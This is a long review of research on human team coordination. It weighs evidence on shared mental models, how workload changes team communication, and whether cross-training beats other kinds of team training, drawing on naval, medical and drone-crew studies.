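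Cooke and colleagues also object to combining individual scores into a team score. Averaging the similarity of every pair treats the members as interchangeable, which poorly describes a team of specialists. They would rather measure the team as a whole, for example by recording when the navigator sends the limits, how the pilot and the photographer settle on a speed and altitude, and how quickly the crew recovers when something blocks the usual exchange. Finally, they hold that team cognition can't be separated from its context, so a crew may coordinate well on one mission and badly on the next even if no one has forgotten anything.

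Defenders of shared knowledge can reply that interaction depends on knowledge. A pilot has to understand the navigator's shorthand for it to be useful, and a navigator who sends the limits before the pilot asks must have some idea of what the pilot needs. Defenders can also cite DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, who found that team process and cohesion (how attached members are to the team) together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. If cognition were only interaction, a separate measure of it should have explained little additional variation.

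That second reply is weaker than it looks. The 18.4% covers team cognition broadly, including transactive memory, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated it by combining correlations from several meta-analyses. The process measures also varied between studies, so Cooke and colleagues could reasonably answer that a finer measure of interaction would have captured the remainder. The flight simulation does not settle the question either. Process accounted for the whole effect of similar models there, which is consistent both with knowledge working through interaction and with interaction being what matters.

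The accounts predict different results when a crew changes. Suppose that an equally well-trained stranger replaces the navigator. If performance depends on matching knowledge, the new crew should perform about as well as the old one from the start. If a team's cognition lies in its interaction, the crew should do worse until its three members have worked out how to coordinate. Both accounts are probably partly right, and the disagreement is largely about whether matching knowledge or interaction is worth measuring and training.

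### When similarity can hurt

Teammates can share an error, like the crew whose members all thought the climb should start at the radius. This suggests that similarity should help teams with accurate models and do little for the others, or even harm them. Lim and Klein report that Mathieu and others found something like this in 2005, with teams performing best when their teamwork models were both similar and of high quality. But in Lim and Klein's own teams, the interaction between similarity and accuracy explained no additional variation in performance.

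I don't find this null result very reassuring. Similarity and accuracy rose together in the Singapore sample, so it probably contained few teams whose members agreed strongly but were wrong, which are the teams the argument is about. Lim and Klein also note that such interactions are hard to detect and that having only 71 teams limited their statistical power.

A team's shared model may also fit conditions that no longer apply. Suppose the drone crew has flown the same aircraft for months and then receives one that climbs more slowly. All three members expect the climb to take the usual time, so the navigator sends the limits at the usual moment, and the aircraft is still climbing when it reaches the target. A crew less sure of what to expect might have asked about the new aircraft first.

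The tank experiment seems to count against this, since the models mattered more in the novel environment. But Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu studied what members knew about how to work together, which may remain correct in an unfamiliar environment. For example, in a new aircraft it is still useful to know that the pilot needs the limits before the climb, but not that the climb takes thirty seconds.

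## What does heavy workload do to a team?

Under heavy workload, a team has more to coordinate and less time to do it. Time pressure in particular lowers performance. In some experiments, the better teams coped with heavy load while asking fewer questions. But busy teams do not reliably switch from asking to anticipating each other's needs. In one of the main experiments, teams relied more on requests as the pace rose.

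### Individual, coordination and team workload

Individual workload is the demand of a person's own job, which for the navigator in the drone crew is planning the route and looking up the limits for each target. Coordination workload is the added demand of sending those limits, answering questions and keeping track of what the pilot already knows. Team workload is the demand on the whole crew relative to its members' combined capacity. A crew can have enough combined capacity and still fail because the navigator has all the urgent work.

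*Effects of Workload on Communication Processes in Decision Making Teams* (Urban, Bowers and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment by Lanzetta and Roby (1956) in which each member of a three-person team needed four pieces of information. In one condition, members started with three pieces and had to get the fourth from a teammate. In the other, they started with two and had to get two more, and teams made significantly more errors. Members needed the same amount of information in both conditions, so the extra errors probably came from the extra exchange.

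Experimenters can raise workload by adding targets, shortening the time for each one, making each one harder to deal with, or giving one member most of the work. Extra targets give a team more to do and more to talk about. A shorter deadline leaves less time to talk while the amount of work stays the same, and an uneven load mainly tests whether teammates notice and help.

The usual measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their own performance, their effort and their frustration, and a weighted formula combines the six ratings. Researchers often average the members' scores, which hides an uneven load. If one member of a three-person crew scores 90 out of 100 and the other two score 30, the average is 50, the same as in a crew where everyone scores 50. Some researchers also give people a side task, such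 as responding to a warning light, and time their responses. A slow response suggests that the main task leaves little attention to spare.

Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, found that the best naval teams in an experiment reported heavier workloads than the weakest ones. The best teams may have been doing more, so a high workload rating does not necessarily mean that a team is struggling.

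### Why busy teams need to anticipate

Talking takes time from both the speaker and the listener. Suppose each target takes the navigator 90 seconds of planning and 30 seconds of answering the pilot's questions. If a new target comes up every four minutes, the navigator is busy half the time and the questions do no harm. If one comes up every two minutes, the navigator has no time to spare. If one comes up every 100 seconds, the navigator has 120 seconds of work to fit into 100 and can't finish it all.

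The crew can save time if the navigator sends all the limits in one ten-second message before the pilot asks. Each target then takes 100 seconds, and the crew can just keep up. If the navigator doesn't know which numbers the pilot needs, the crew can save the same time only by having the pilot guess the altitude instead of asking, and the guess may be wrong.

A question that helps one team member can distract the others, who may have to listen in case it is relevant to them. An older National Academies report on crews facing sudden rises in workload describes tank crews who must monitor several communication channels at once for relevant information.

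### Do busy teams talk less?

In an experiment by Kleinman and Serfaty (1989), pairs of people shared out resources to deal with incoming tasks. As the theory predicts, pairs under high workload talked less than those under low or moderate workload but passed resources to each other about as often. At lower workloads a transfer usually followed a request, whereas at high workload people tended to transfer resources without being asked. In *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, Serfaty and Kleinman (1990) hypothesized more generally that teams coordinate explicitly when workload is low and shift to implicit coordination as it rises.

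Larger teams did not show the same drop in talk. Urban and colleagues had 36 teams of five students defend a base in a naval simulation while also watching for warning signals. Destroying a target used up two kinds of resource, which members could transfer to one another. High workload meant that the average target required seven units of each kind instead of five. The researchers also compared three ways of organising a team:

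- In non-hierarchical teams, all five members could find targets, transfer resources and shoot.
- In hierarchical teams, three members found targets, one allocated resources and one shot.
- In "product" teams, four members each did every job within their own quarter of the radar screen, and the fifth saw everything but could only transfer resources.

The researchers coded five minutes of conversation from each of the 24 non-hierarchical and product teams. Workload had no overall effect on how often members asked questions, answered them or made statements. Under low workload, higher- and lower-scoring teams asked about the same number of questions, but under high workload the higher-scoring teams asked significantly fewer. Urban and colleagues suggest that members of these teams anticipated one another's needs. The lower-scoring teams could also have asked more questions because they were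 losing track of their targets. The comparison is small, with three teams in each combination of workload, structure and performance.

The high-workload condition also may not have overloaded anyone. Overall workload ratings were no higher than in the low-workload condition. Teams destroyed fewer targets, but some of that decline would have happened even with perfect coordination, because each target used more resources and teams had the same supply. The team score, which gave more points for targets that needed more resources, did not fall significantly.

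*Effects Of Workload And Structure On Team Processes And Performance* (1996), by Urban's group, then separated time pressure from the demand for resources. Time pressure significantly lowered performance. Greater demand for resources did not, although teams in that condition made fewer statements about which resources were available. This is better evidence that time pressure harms performance, and it fits the idea that coordination suffers when teams have no time for it. It also means that "high workload" may refer to quite different conditions in different experiments.

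Less talk is not always a good sign, either. In the group's earlier work, teams that talked more performed better when everyone had the same information and abilities, but worse when members had specialised roles. *Workload, Team Structure, And Communication In Team Performance* (Urban, Bowers and colleagues, 1995) again reports communication differences between effective and ineffective teams. It studied 24 teams with the same two structures as the 24 whose conversation the group had already coded. They are probably the same teams, so this is not independent confirmation.

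### The anticipation ratio

A team can talk less because its members anticipate one another or because they have stopped coordinating. The anticipation ratio helps to distinguish the two. It is the number of messages members send without being asked, divided by the number of requests they make. If a crew sends 30 unprompted messages and makes 10 requests on a quiet mission, its ratio is 30/10 = 3.0. If it sends 24 and makes 6 on a busy mission, its ratio is 24/6 = 4.0. The total has fallen from 40 messages to 30, but a larger share of them reflects anticipation.

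Serfaty, Entin and their colleagues tested whether training could produce this shift. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes the experiment. Twelve five-person teams, made up almost entirely of military officers, worked in a simulated naval combat centre, where they had to identify aircraft and ships and decide which were threats. Each team completed a low-stress scenario and a high-stress one, which had more aircraft and ships, then another of each after the training stage. Four teams learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt how they coordinated, four had the same training plus regular briefings from their leader, and four had no coordination training.

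Serfaty reports that the training improved performance, especially under high stress, and led members to anticipate one another more. The experiment provides some of the most direct support for the theory because the experimenters decided which teams to train. However, the training covered several skills at once, so the experiment does not show that anticipation alone produced the improvement. Green, who analysed the same experiment, found no conclusive effect of stress level itself on performance.

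Sperry compared the post-training scenarios of the four teams that observers rated highest with those of the three they rated lowest. The best teams had a higher anticipation ratio (1.97, against 1.65), as expected, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.099). Leaders of the best teams volunteered more messages per minute (1.24, against 0.78), and their subordinates made fewer requests (0.94, against 1.24). It seems plausible that the subordinates asked less because their leaders had already told them what they needed.

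The effect of stress went against the hypothesis. These seven teams exchanged about 8.0 messages per minute under high stress and 6.1 under low stress. Unprompted messages rose by 30%, but requests rose by 48%. The anticipation ratio also changed during the scenarios, which began quietly and became busier:

| | First 11 minutes | Next 6 minutes | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
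| High stress | 2.09 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

As the scenario went on, the teams in Sperry's study increasingly anticipated each other's needs under low stress, but relied more on requests under high stress. The high-stress scenarios had more aircraft and ships to ask about, which may explain part of the increase in requests. Even so, the results suggest that being busy is not enough to make teams coordinate implicitly. Sperry combined teams with and without coordination training and tested more than 50 measures of communication on only seven teams, so any single difference could be due to chance.

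The ratio can also mislead because it counts messages whether or not they are useful. A navigator could raise it by reading out numbers nobody needs, and a leader could lower it by asking good questions. In Sperry's data, leaders of the best teams volunteered information about as often as leaders of the weakest teams but requested it more than twice as often, so their ratio for information was lower. Sperry suggests that they knew better what to ask. For example, a weak leader might ask only for an aircraft's bearing and range, while a strong one would also ask for its altitude and history.

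### Losing sight of the team

Workload can also change what people pay attention to. Psychologists have long found that people under stress concentrate on fewer things. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?*, proposed that stress narrows team members' attention from the team to their own task. In their experiment, members under stress were more likely to lose this team perspective, and teams that lost it performed worse.

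This could make even a well-trained crew worse at anticipating each other's needs. It may be why a navigator who is busy with a route change sends the limits late despite knowing when the pilot needs them.

Observers' ratings of the seven naval teams are consistent with this narrowing. Coordination ratings fell from 5.03 under low stress to 4.13 under high stress, and they fell much further in the weakest teams (from 3.53 to 2.03) than in the best ones (from 6.15 to 5.70). Ratings of team orientation and of how closely members monitored one another also fell, but not quite significantly. However, the observers could see how busy each scenario was, which may have influenced their ratings.

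How a team divides its work may have a similar effect. In the 1993 experiment, each member of a product team guarded one area. These teams had the lowest team scores but responded fastest to two of the three individual watchkeeping tasks. Urban and colleagues suggest that the members may have concentrated on their individual tasks at the expense of the shared one.

### Taking over a teammate's work

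Backup behaviour means helping with a teammate's job, including taking over part of it. It is most useful when one person has too much to do and another has time to spare. Suppose the navigator has 120 seconds of work for every 100 seconds available, while the photographer has only 60. The photographer takes over looking up the altitude limits. This adds 30 seconds to the photographer's work but removes only 20 from the navigator's, because the photographer is less practised at it. The navigator now has 100 seconds of work and the photographer has 90, so the crew can keep up.

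If the photographer already had 85 seconds of work, the same help would bring the total to 115, and the photographs would be late even though the limits arrived on time. Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) reported a similar problem in *Harmful Help*. Team members who gave a lot of help neglected their own work, especially when the workload was evenly spread, and those who received a lot of help did less of their own work later.

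A helper therefore needs to know how to do the other job and who is overloaded at that moment. *Awareness and C2 Organizational Structure* says that members of military command teams who are aware of one another's workload can shift work to someone with time to spare. Cross-training can teach the photographer to look up altitude limits, but the photographer still has to notice when the navigator is falling behind. For this reason, the naval training that Green describes included monitoring teammates and offering help.

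More overlap between jobs is not always better. Kleinman and Serfaty found that pairs performed best with a lot of overlap when workload was low or moderate, but with only partial overlap when it was high. They suggest that full overlap gave busy people too much information to absorb. Urban, Bowers and colleagues (1992), in *Effects of hierarchical structure and workload on the performance*, extended the experiment to larger teams and report that their main findings differed. Their five-person teams performed better at both levels of workload when everyone could do every job than when members specialised. The best amount of overlap probably depends on the task, so these results do not support a general rule that everyone should be able to do everything.

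### When shared knowledge should matter most

To test whether shared knowledge helps most under heavy load, experimenters have to compare its benefit at different levels of workload. If crews with good knowledge of one another's jobs photograph 90% of targets on quiet missions and other crews photograph 85%, the theory predicts a wider gap on busy missions, such as 70% against 50%. Better scores at both levels would not be enough to support the theory, because cross-trained crews might simply have had more practice with the simulation.

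The prediction has limits. If a quiet mission is so easy that every crew gets nearly full marks, the gap between crews will be small whatever its cause. If a mission is so hard that nobody can keep up, knowledge will not help. The knowledge also has to fit the situation. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* argues that implicit coordination works best while a team carries out its task, and explicit coordination works best during the transitions between such phases. When the task changes and the shared model no longer fits, the team may have to change how much it relies on each kind of coordination. *Coordination restructuring in team training*, a 2026 study of emergency medical teams, found that when coordination became disordered, the better teams combined standard behaviours with speaking up and monitoring.

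Teams probably also need to acquire the knowledge before they are overloaded. In an experiment by Johnson, teams learned less under heavier workload, and the effect persisted after the workload fell. To test the prediction, experimenters therefore have to train some teams and not others, give them time to learn, and then compare both groups under light and heavy load, as some cross-training experiments did.

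## Does cross-training improve human teams?

Cross-training reliably teaches people about their teammates' jobs, but its benefit to team performance is much less certain. In one early experiment it helped teams overall, and in the next it helped only busy ones. In a third, the benefits were weak. In a fourth, cross-trained teams did worse than teams whose members had spent the same number of sessions practising their own jobs.

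There are also few experiments on cross-training. LaJoie and Sterling (1999), in *A Review and Annotated Bibliography of the Literature*, searched ten years of team research for the US Army. The terms "team" and "cross training" returned 23 items, of which they judged three potentially useful, while "team" and "communication" returned 1,124. They still accepted most of the theory, calling the shared mental model a necessary component of implicit coordination and listing cross-training among the ways to build one.

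### Two early experiments

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, studied 80 male undergraduates in teams that either received cross-training or did not, under either high or low workload. The cross-trained teams had better teamwork, communication and task performance. The researchers also predicted that the benefit would depend on workload, but the data did not support this.

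Cannon-Bowers and colleagues then replicated and extended this work with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. Members of the cross-trained teams rotated through one another's positions. They learned more about their teammates' jobs than members of the other teams did, but cross-training made an important difference only under high workload.

This second result is the best single piece of evidence for the theory. Extra practice with the simulation should normally have helped on quiet runs too, so the pattern looks more like the effect of anticipation. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues suggest that cross-training may let teams coordinate without talking. But the quiet runs may have been too easy to show a difference between the teams.

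The second experiment also only partly replicated the first. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues consider the two together strong support for cross-training. Both do show that it can help, but the first would lead a trainer to cross-train every crew, and the second to save the expense for crews that expect to be very busy.

### How cross-training changed mental models

Marks and colleagues next examined the steps between training and performance in two computer-simulation experiments, with 45 and 49 teams. In both, cross-training helped members develop shared models of how the team interacts. Teams with more similar models tended to coordinate better, and teams that coordinated better tended to perform better. This path accounted for the link between models and performance.

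Suppose, for example, that the similarity of teammates' mental models correlates 0.5 with coordination, and coordination correlates 0.6 with performance. If similar models help only by improving coordination, similarity should correlate about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with performance. If the actual correlation is 0.45, similarity must also be related to performance in some other way, perhaps because teams with similar models were also better at the individual parts of the task.

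As in the earlier tank experiment, the researchers could assign the training but not the teams' mental models or coordination, so the mediation result is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. Members who take a strong interest in the simulation may learn more about each other's roles, coordinate more carefully and score higher, even if none of these affects the others.

The two experiments had inconsistent results on how deep the training has to be. The effect of depth is harder to test than whether training works at all, because every group compared learns something about the other roles. If telling the navigator about the pilot's job provides most of the benefit, watching the pilot at work can add only a little, and an experiment needs many teams to detect a small difference.

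Sabella compared positional clarification (hearing about another role) with positional modelling (watching it) in 45 three-person teams of psychology students flying simulated helicopter missions. Cross-training made members' mental models more accurate and more similar, but only accuracy predicted how well the teams coordinated.

Sabella also measured backup behaviour. Teams whose members helped one another more often and more effectively performed better, but neither the accuracy nor the similarity of their mental models predicted how often or how well they helped. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people help more once they understand a teammate's job. The members may have known how to help but not noticed who needed it.

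Sabella's 45 teams are probably the same as the 45 in the first experiment by Marks and colleagues. Sabella is the second author of that paper, and both works study cross-training, mental models and coordination in simulations. If so, there are two independent samples here, not three, and the same data led to different emphases. In the dissertation, Sabella attributes better coordination to accurate mental models, while in the article, Marks and colleagues attribute it to shared ones. A difference in how the researchers scored the models could explain this.

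It matters for the theory whether coordination improves because teammates' mental models become more accurate or because they become more similar. If cross-training teaches the navigator that the pilot needs time to climb, the navigator can send the altitude limits early. This helps the crew even if the photographer still doesn't know how long a climb takes. If accuracy is what improves coordination, then cross-training works because individuals understand their teammates' jobs, and the growing similarity of their models is a by-product.

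### Is a short version enough?

Rotation takes a lot of time, so researchers have looked for quicker methods. In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and Kiekel (2000) compared "conceptual" cross-training, which concentrated on teamwork knowledge, with full cross-training and two control conditions. After training, three-person teams flew two simulated helicopter missions.

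Teams with full cross-training learned more about one another's jobs than teams in any other condition, in both taskwork and teamwork. The evidence that they also performed better was weak, and there was hardly any evidence for conceptual cross-training. *Measuring team knowledge* reports the same knowledge advantage for full cross-training among 36 teams. It appears to describe the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations.

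Splitting 36 teams across four conditions would put about nine in each. With groups that small, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a training effect. "Weak support" could therefore mean that cross-training had a useful benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm, or that it had none.

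The results for knowledge are more informative. The conceptual version was meant to teach teamwork knowledge directly, but teams with full cross-training learned more even of that. According to a summary by the UCSD Department of Psychiatry, the researchers suggest that people may need to learn about a teammate's tasks before they can learn how the team should work together. At the drone station, an instructor can tell a navigator to send the altitude limits early, but a navigator who has never seen how long the aircraft takes to climb and settle will have little idea how early that is.

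The Team Model Trainer, a PC program for the US Navy described by Duncan, gave more encouraging results. It plays simulated conversations between team members and shows scenarios designed to teach how the team's roles fit together. Findings with Navy personnel suggest that it improved their knowledge of other roles and their teams' performance. Duncan recommends using it alongside other team training, with immediate feedback and practice in communicating.

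This does not necessarily contradict the result for conceptual cross-training. The Navy personnel probably already knew something about ships, radar and one another's duties, so a program about roles could build on that knowledge. Teams new to a simulation first have to learn what the jobs are. A short course may therefore work for experienced crews and fail with beginners, although neither study compared the two groups directly.

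### The cost in lost practice

Cross-training takes time that team members could otherwise spend learning their own jobs. McCann, Baranski and colleagues (2000) examined this trade-off in *On the Utility of Experiential Cross-Training for Team Decision Making Under Time Stress*. Three-person teams completed three training sessions on a simulated naval surveillance task, followed by three exercise sessions under time stress.

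In the cross-trained group, each team member spent one whole training session in each of the three positions. Two other groups, one of them the controls, received no cross-training. At the start of the exercise, the experimenters unexpectedly moved members of the cross-trained group and the non-control group to different positions. The controls stayed in the same positions throughout.

The control teams, which had no cross-training, improved faster during training, almost inevitably, because the cross-trained members started a new job in every session. More importantly, the cross-trained teams still had not reached the control teams' level during the exercise. However, the unexpected move significantly harmed the control teams at once but did not significantly harm the cross-trained teams.

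The groups differed a good deal in how much practice they had in the jobs they were about to do:

| Group | Earlier sessions in the position held at the start of the exercise |
|---|---|
| Cross-trained, then moved | 1 |
| Not cross-trained, then moved | 0 |
| Controls | 3 |

The table suggests that differences in practice could explain both results without shared mental models. The controls had three times as much practice in their jobs as the cross-trained members, and the cross-trained members had done their new jobs before, unlike the second group. The cross-trained teams were also used to changing places, so one more change probably disrupted them less.

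Another weakness of the comparison with the controls is that the cross-trained teams both received different training and changed positions. The experiment would have needed a fourth group that received cross-training but kept its positions to separate the two effects. Such teams might have done better than the ones that moved, but the lack of a significant drop after the move suggests that the gain would have been modest.

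Even so, the experiment makes the practical choice clearer than the others do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a specialised crew scores 80 on an ordinary mission but 60 when members have to swap jobs, while a cross-trained crew scores 74 on both. If swaps happen on a proportion p of missions, the specialised crew averages 80 − 20p. This equals 74 when p is 0.3, so cross-training is worthwhile only if members swap jobs on more than 30% of missions. The threshold would be much lower if a failed swap could sink a ship. Cross-training can therefore protect a team when members have to swap jobs but still lower its usual performance.

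### Why the workload results disagree

Four of these experiments bear on the prediction that cross-training helps most when a team is under pressure:

| Experiment | Type of cross-training | How the demand varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpe and colleagues | Cross-training or none | High or low workload | Helped overall, with no support for the predicted interaction |
| Cannon-Bowers and colleagues | Rotation | High or low workload | Important only under high workload |
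| Sabella | Clarification and modelling | More or less complex environment | No interaction with complexity |
| McCann and colleagues | Rotation within a fixed number of sessions | Time stress in every exercise session | Cross-trained teams stayed below controls |

Only the first two test the prediction directly. McCann and colleagues did not also compare the groups in an unhurried exercise, so we can't tell from their results whether time stress made the gap larger or smaller. Sabella varied complexity, which is related to workload but different from it. People on a complicated mission may have more to understand but still have plenty of time to ask questions, in which case anticipation would save them little.

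Task interdependence could explain the disagreement between the first two. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found that rotation worked for a highly interdependent task, and suggested that the kind of cross-training a team needs may depend on its task. At the drone station, for example, the navigator would not need to anticipate the pilot's questions if the pilot's own screen showed every altitude limit, however busy the crew was. But Cannon-Bowers and colleagues used only one task, so to test this explanation, researchers would have to give the same training to teams doing more and less interdependent versions of the same job.

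The depth of training doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because rotation, the deepest form, appears in both the most and least favourable experiments. The amount of practice may matter more. If experimenters add cross-training to a full course in each member's own job, the cross-trained teams lose no practice in those jobs and may gain from extra time with the simulation. If they keep the total time fixed, as McCann and colleagues did, the cross-trained teams start the test with less skill in their own jobs. Heavy workload could then hurt them more, because people who are still learning a job have little attention to spare for anyone else's.

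Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. Eighty people can form at most 40 teams, so Volpe and colleagues had no more than about ten teams in each of their four conditions. Even if cross-training had no effect under low workload and raised scores by a full standard deviation under high workload, an experiment of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant interaction. The lack of a significant interaction is therefore weak evidence against the prediction.

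If cross-training has a significant benefit under high workload but not under low workload, it does not follow that the two benefits differ. Showing that workload matters requires a direct test of the difference between them. Suppose cross-training raises scores by 10 points under high workload and 6 points under low workload, each with a standard error of 4. The first benefit is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant, and the second is 1.5, which is not. But the difference between them is only 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.7, so the data would be consistent with equal benefits.

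A better experiment would also include teams that spent the extra time practising their own jobs. If cross-trained teams outperformed these teams only under heavy load, and sent more information before teammates asked for it, that would strongly support the theory. If both groups improved equally, practice would be the more likely explanation.

### Hospitals and factories

Most of this evidence comes from people who had just met. LaJoie and Sterling point out that experimenters typically use ad hoc groups of students, who often lack the common goals and shared history of real teams. Such students may benefit more from cross-training than a working crew would, because they start out knowing nothing about one another's jobs, or less, because they have barely learned their own.

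Medical studies of cross-training involve people who already have a profession. Hedges and colleagues (2019) used simulation to train physician and pharmacist residents together, and the UCSD Department of Psychiatry reports that the cross-trained group's teamwork scores improved significantly. Physicians and pharmacists have long, separate educations, so neither is likely to learn enough to do the other's job. Cross-training them therefore has to work mainly by improving their understanding of each other's work, which fits the theory more closely than training people to fill in for one another.

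Bäker, Maisano and Mestres (2023) studied a course for leaders of medical teams that bring together several specialties. Afterwards, the participants rated their own teamwork and conflict resolution more highly, and both they and external assessors reported better communication and leadership. The assessors' reports carry more weight, because people who have just finished a course may believe they have improved even if they have not.

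These results are encouraging, but they concern how people worked together, and better teamwork scores do not guarantee better treatment. A course can also teach people what assessors like to see. For instance, a pharmacist may learn to say aloud that a dose looks high, which would improve a teamwork score even if the physician had already noticed. To show that patients benefit, researchers would need to count outcomes such as medication errors, and ideally compare them with those of teams that had spent the same time on other training.

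In factories, cross-training helps because someone else can run a machine when its usual operator is busy, not because workers get better at anticipating one another. Bokhorst, Slomp and Molleman (2004) used a model and simulations to compare policies for deciding which workers should learn which jobs. They looked at how long work took to pass through the factory and how evenly it was shared, and found that the best policy depended on how production was organised.

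### How much of the causal chain holds?

The first link in the proposed chain, from cross-training to knowledge of other members' jobs, has the most consistent support. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues and Cooke and colleagues both found it with full cross-training. It is also the least surprising link, since cross-training teaches those jobs directly. Still, the conceptual version failed, which shows that the link depends on how the training works.

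The second link, which leads to more similar mental models, has reasonable support. Marks and colleagues found it in both experiments, Sabella also reports it, and *Training adaptive teams* found that cross-training increased shared teamwork knowledge in drone crews. But these studies mostly show that the training changed the models. They don't show that members' models became similar because each person learned about the others' jobs. Three people who sit through the same briefing will probably agree more afterwards, even if they remember little about each role.

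The third link, from similar models to implicit coordination, is weaker. Marks and colleagues found that shared models were associated with better coordination, and Sabella found this association for accurate models but not for similar ones. But good coordination can also be explicit, as when teammates ask clear questions at the right time. LaJoie and Sterling acknowledge that implicit coordination is very difficult to measure, which may be why the strongest argument for it here is based on how busy teams performed.

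The mediation results for the last link, from coordination to performance, are favourable, but favourable results at every step do not guarantee a large overall benefit. The pooled correlation between the similarity of team members' mental models and performance is about 0.3. If all of that correlation were causal and cross-training raised similarity by a full standard deviation, performance would rise by about 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment with 20 cross-trained teams and 20 other teams would have about a 15% chance of detecting a benefit of that size. An 80% chance would require about 175 teams in each group, and the largest experiment described here had 49 teams in total.

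This makes the weak result of Cooke and colleagues unsurprising and casts some doubt on the favourable ones. When a small experiment finds a significant benefit, the estimate is likely too high, or the training may have helped in ways other than making members' mental models more similar, such as giving them more practice with the simulation. A small benefit would be consistent with the meta-analysis *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams*, which found that team training in general had a small-to-moderate effect. A small benefit could still be worth having on a warship or in an operating theatre, but a trainer would have to weigh it against what members could achieve by spending the same hours on their own jobs.

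## Does cross-training do better than other team training?

The few studies that compare cross-training with other team training give little reason to prefer it. In a 2007 meta-analysis, team training worked better when it included more practice in coordinating and adapting, but not when it included more cross-training. In an experiment with drone crews, cross-training prepared teams for surprises better than drilling a fixed procedure did, but not as well as training that repeatedly disrupted their routine. This evidence comes from a small number of teams.

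### What trainees do in the alternatives

In procedural training, a team practises one standard way of doing the task until it becomes routine. For example, the navigator always sends the speed limits before the altitude limits, and the pilot always confirms both. The team members don't need to know the reason for this order.

In coordination and adaptation training, team members practise adjusting how they work together as conditions change. For example, the navigator learns to notice when the crew is getting busy and to send the limits without waiting for the pilot to ask. The naval teams that learned to recognise signs of stress received this kind of training. Like cross-training, it aims for implicit coordination, but trainees practise the behaviour itself without first learning another job.

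In guided self-correction, a team reviews its own teamwork after an exercise, and a facilitator keeps the discussion to a few topics, such as how members passed on information. The pilot might point out that the limits arrived late three times, and the crew would then agree on when the navigator should send them. In an ordinary debrief, an instructor goes through the events in order and does much of the talking.

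In perturbation training, trainers repeatedly disrupt the team's usual way of coordinating so that the team must find another. For example, they might cut the link between the navigator and the pilot without warning. The crew then has to discover that the photographer can relay the limits to the pilot.

### The 2007 meta-analysis

In *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams*, Salas, Nichols and Driskell pooled 28 effect sizes from seven studies. Overall, team training correlated 0.29 with performance, which is a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations with equal numbers of trained and untrained teams. By type of training, the figures were 0.61 for coordination and adaptation, 0.45 for guided self-correction and −0.09 for cross-training.

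The three figures do not seem to measure how much better each method is than no training. Salas, Nichols and Driskell wanted to know what each component contributed, and they describe the benefit of training as depending on how much a programme involved each one. On that reading, the last figure, −0.09, means that programmes with more cross-training worked about as well as programmes with less. This would not necessarily contradict the experiments in which cross-training helped.

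This can happen even if every programme works. Suppose two programmes consist largely of cross-training and raise scores by 6 and 10 points, while two others contain none and raise them by 7 and 10. The correlation between the presence of cross-training and the size of the gain is then −0.14, because the programmes without it raise scores slightly more on average.

Cross-training may also look weak because teams that spend most of their training hours learning other people's jobs have fewer left for practising coordination. The figure for cross-training therefore partly reflects the absence of other training components. Averaging would also hide a benefit that appears only under heavy workload, as the benefit did in the teams that Cannon-Bowers and colleagues trained by rotation.

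Seven studies are too few for a firm ranking, and effect sizes from the same study are not independent evidence. If we treat the component figures as ordinary correlations and count each study once, the 95% interval for cross-training is about −0.79 to 0.71. If we make the generous assumption that all 28 effect sizes are independent, the interval narrows to −0.45 to 0.29, and the one for coordination and adaptation training is 0.31 to 0.80. The advantage of coordination training is therefore plausible, but we can't tell from this analysis whether cross-training is useless, mildly helpful or mildly harmful.

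Salas, Nichols and Driskell conclude that the best training would teach members to change their coordination strategies and manage with less communication. This supports part of the theory behind cross-training and casts doubt only on the idea that having members learn one another's jobs is the best way to teach them to do this.

### What larger meta-analyses add

Salas, DiazGranados and colleagues (2008), in *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?*, assembled a much larger database of 93 effect sizes from 2,650 teams. They caution that effects had varied so much between studies that their true strength was hard to determine. Their own analysis found moderate benefits for what members knew, how they felt about the team, how they worked together and how well they performed. How much teams benefited depended on the training's content, the team's size and whether its membership was stable.

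This is good evidence for team training in general, but it does not show whether cross-training is effective. Different methods can teach the same content. For example, a navigator can learn when the pilot needs the altitude limits by flying the aircraft, discussing a failed mission or listening to a lecture. An average over many methods can also be favourable even if one of them contributes little.

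Other meta-analyses have the same limitation. Delise, Gorman and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Team Training on Team Outcomes*, found benefits in 21 studies, including on objective measures of how well teams did the task. They wanted to examine whether the delivery method mattered, but too few studies gave the necessary information. McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, analysed only controlled experiments and found medium-sized effects on teamwork and performance across 72 interventions. Trainers can be fairly confident that some team training is better than none, but much less sure which kind to choose.

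In one comparison covered by *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, a review of research on teams outside medicine, teams with cross-training had a more positive emotional experience than teams with another kind of training. This may matter to people who have to keep working together, but it doesn't show that cross-training made them better at the work. The review found only three studies that explicitly discussed training teams for stressful situations. In one of them, on naval cadets, both groups received cross-training, so the comparison can't show whether it helped.

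### Guided self-correction in the Navy and Army

Some direct evidence for guided self-correction comes from working teams. Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2008), in *Guided Team Self-Correction*, compared it with the more usual debrief in US Navy command and control teams. In the first study, teams that used guided self-correction developed more accurate mental models of teamwork. In the second, teams that used it worked together better and achieved better results.

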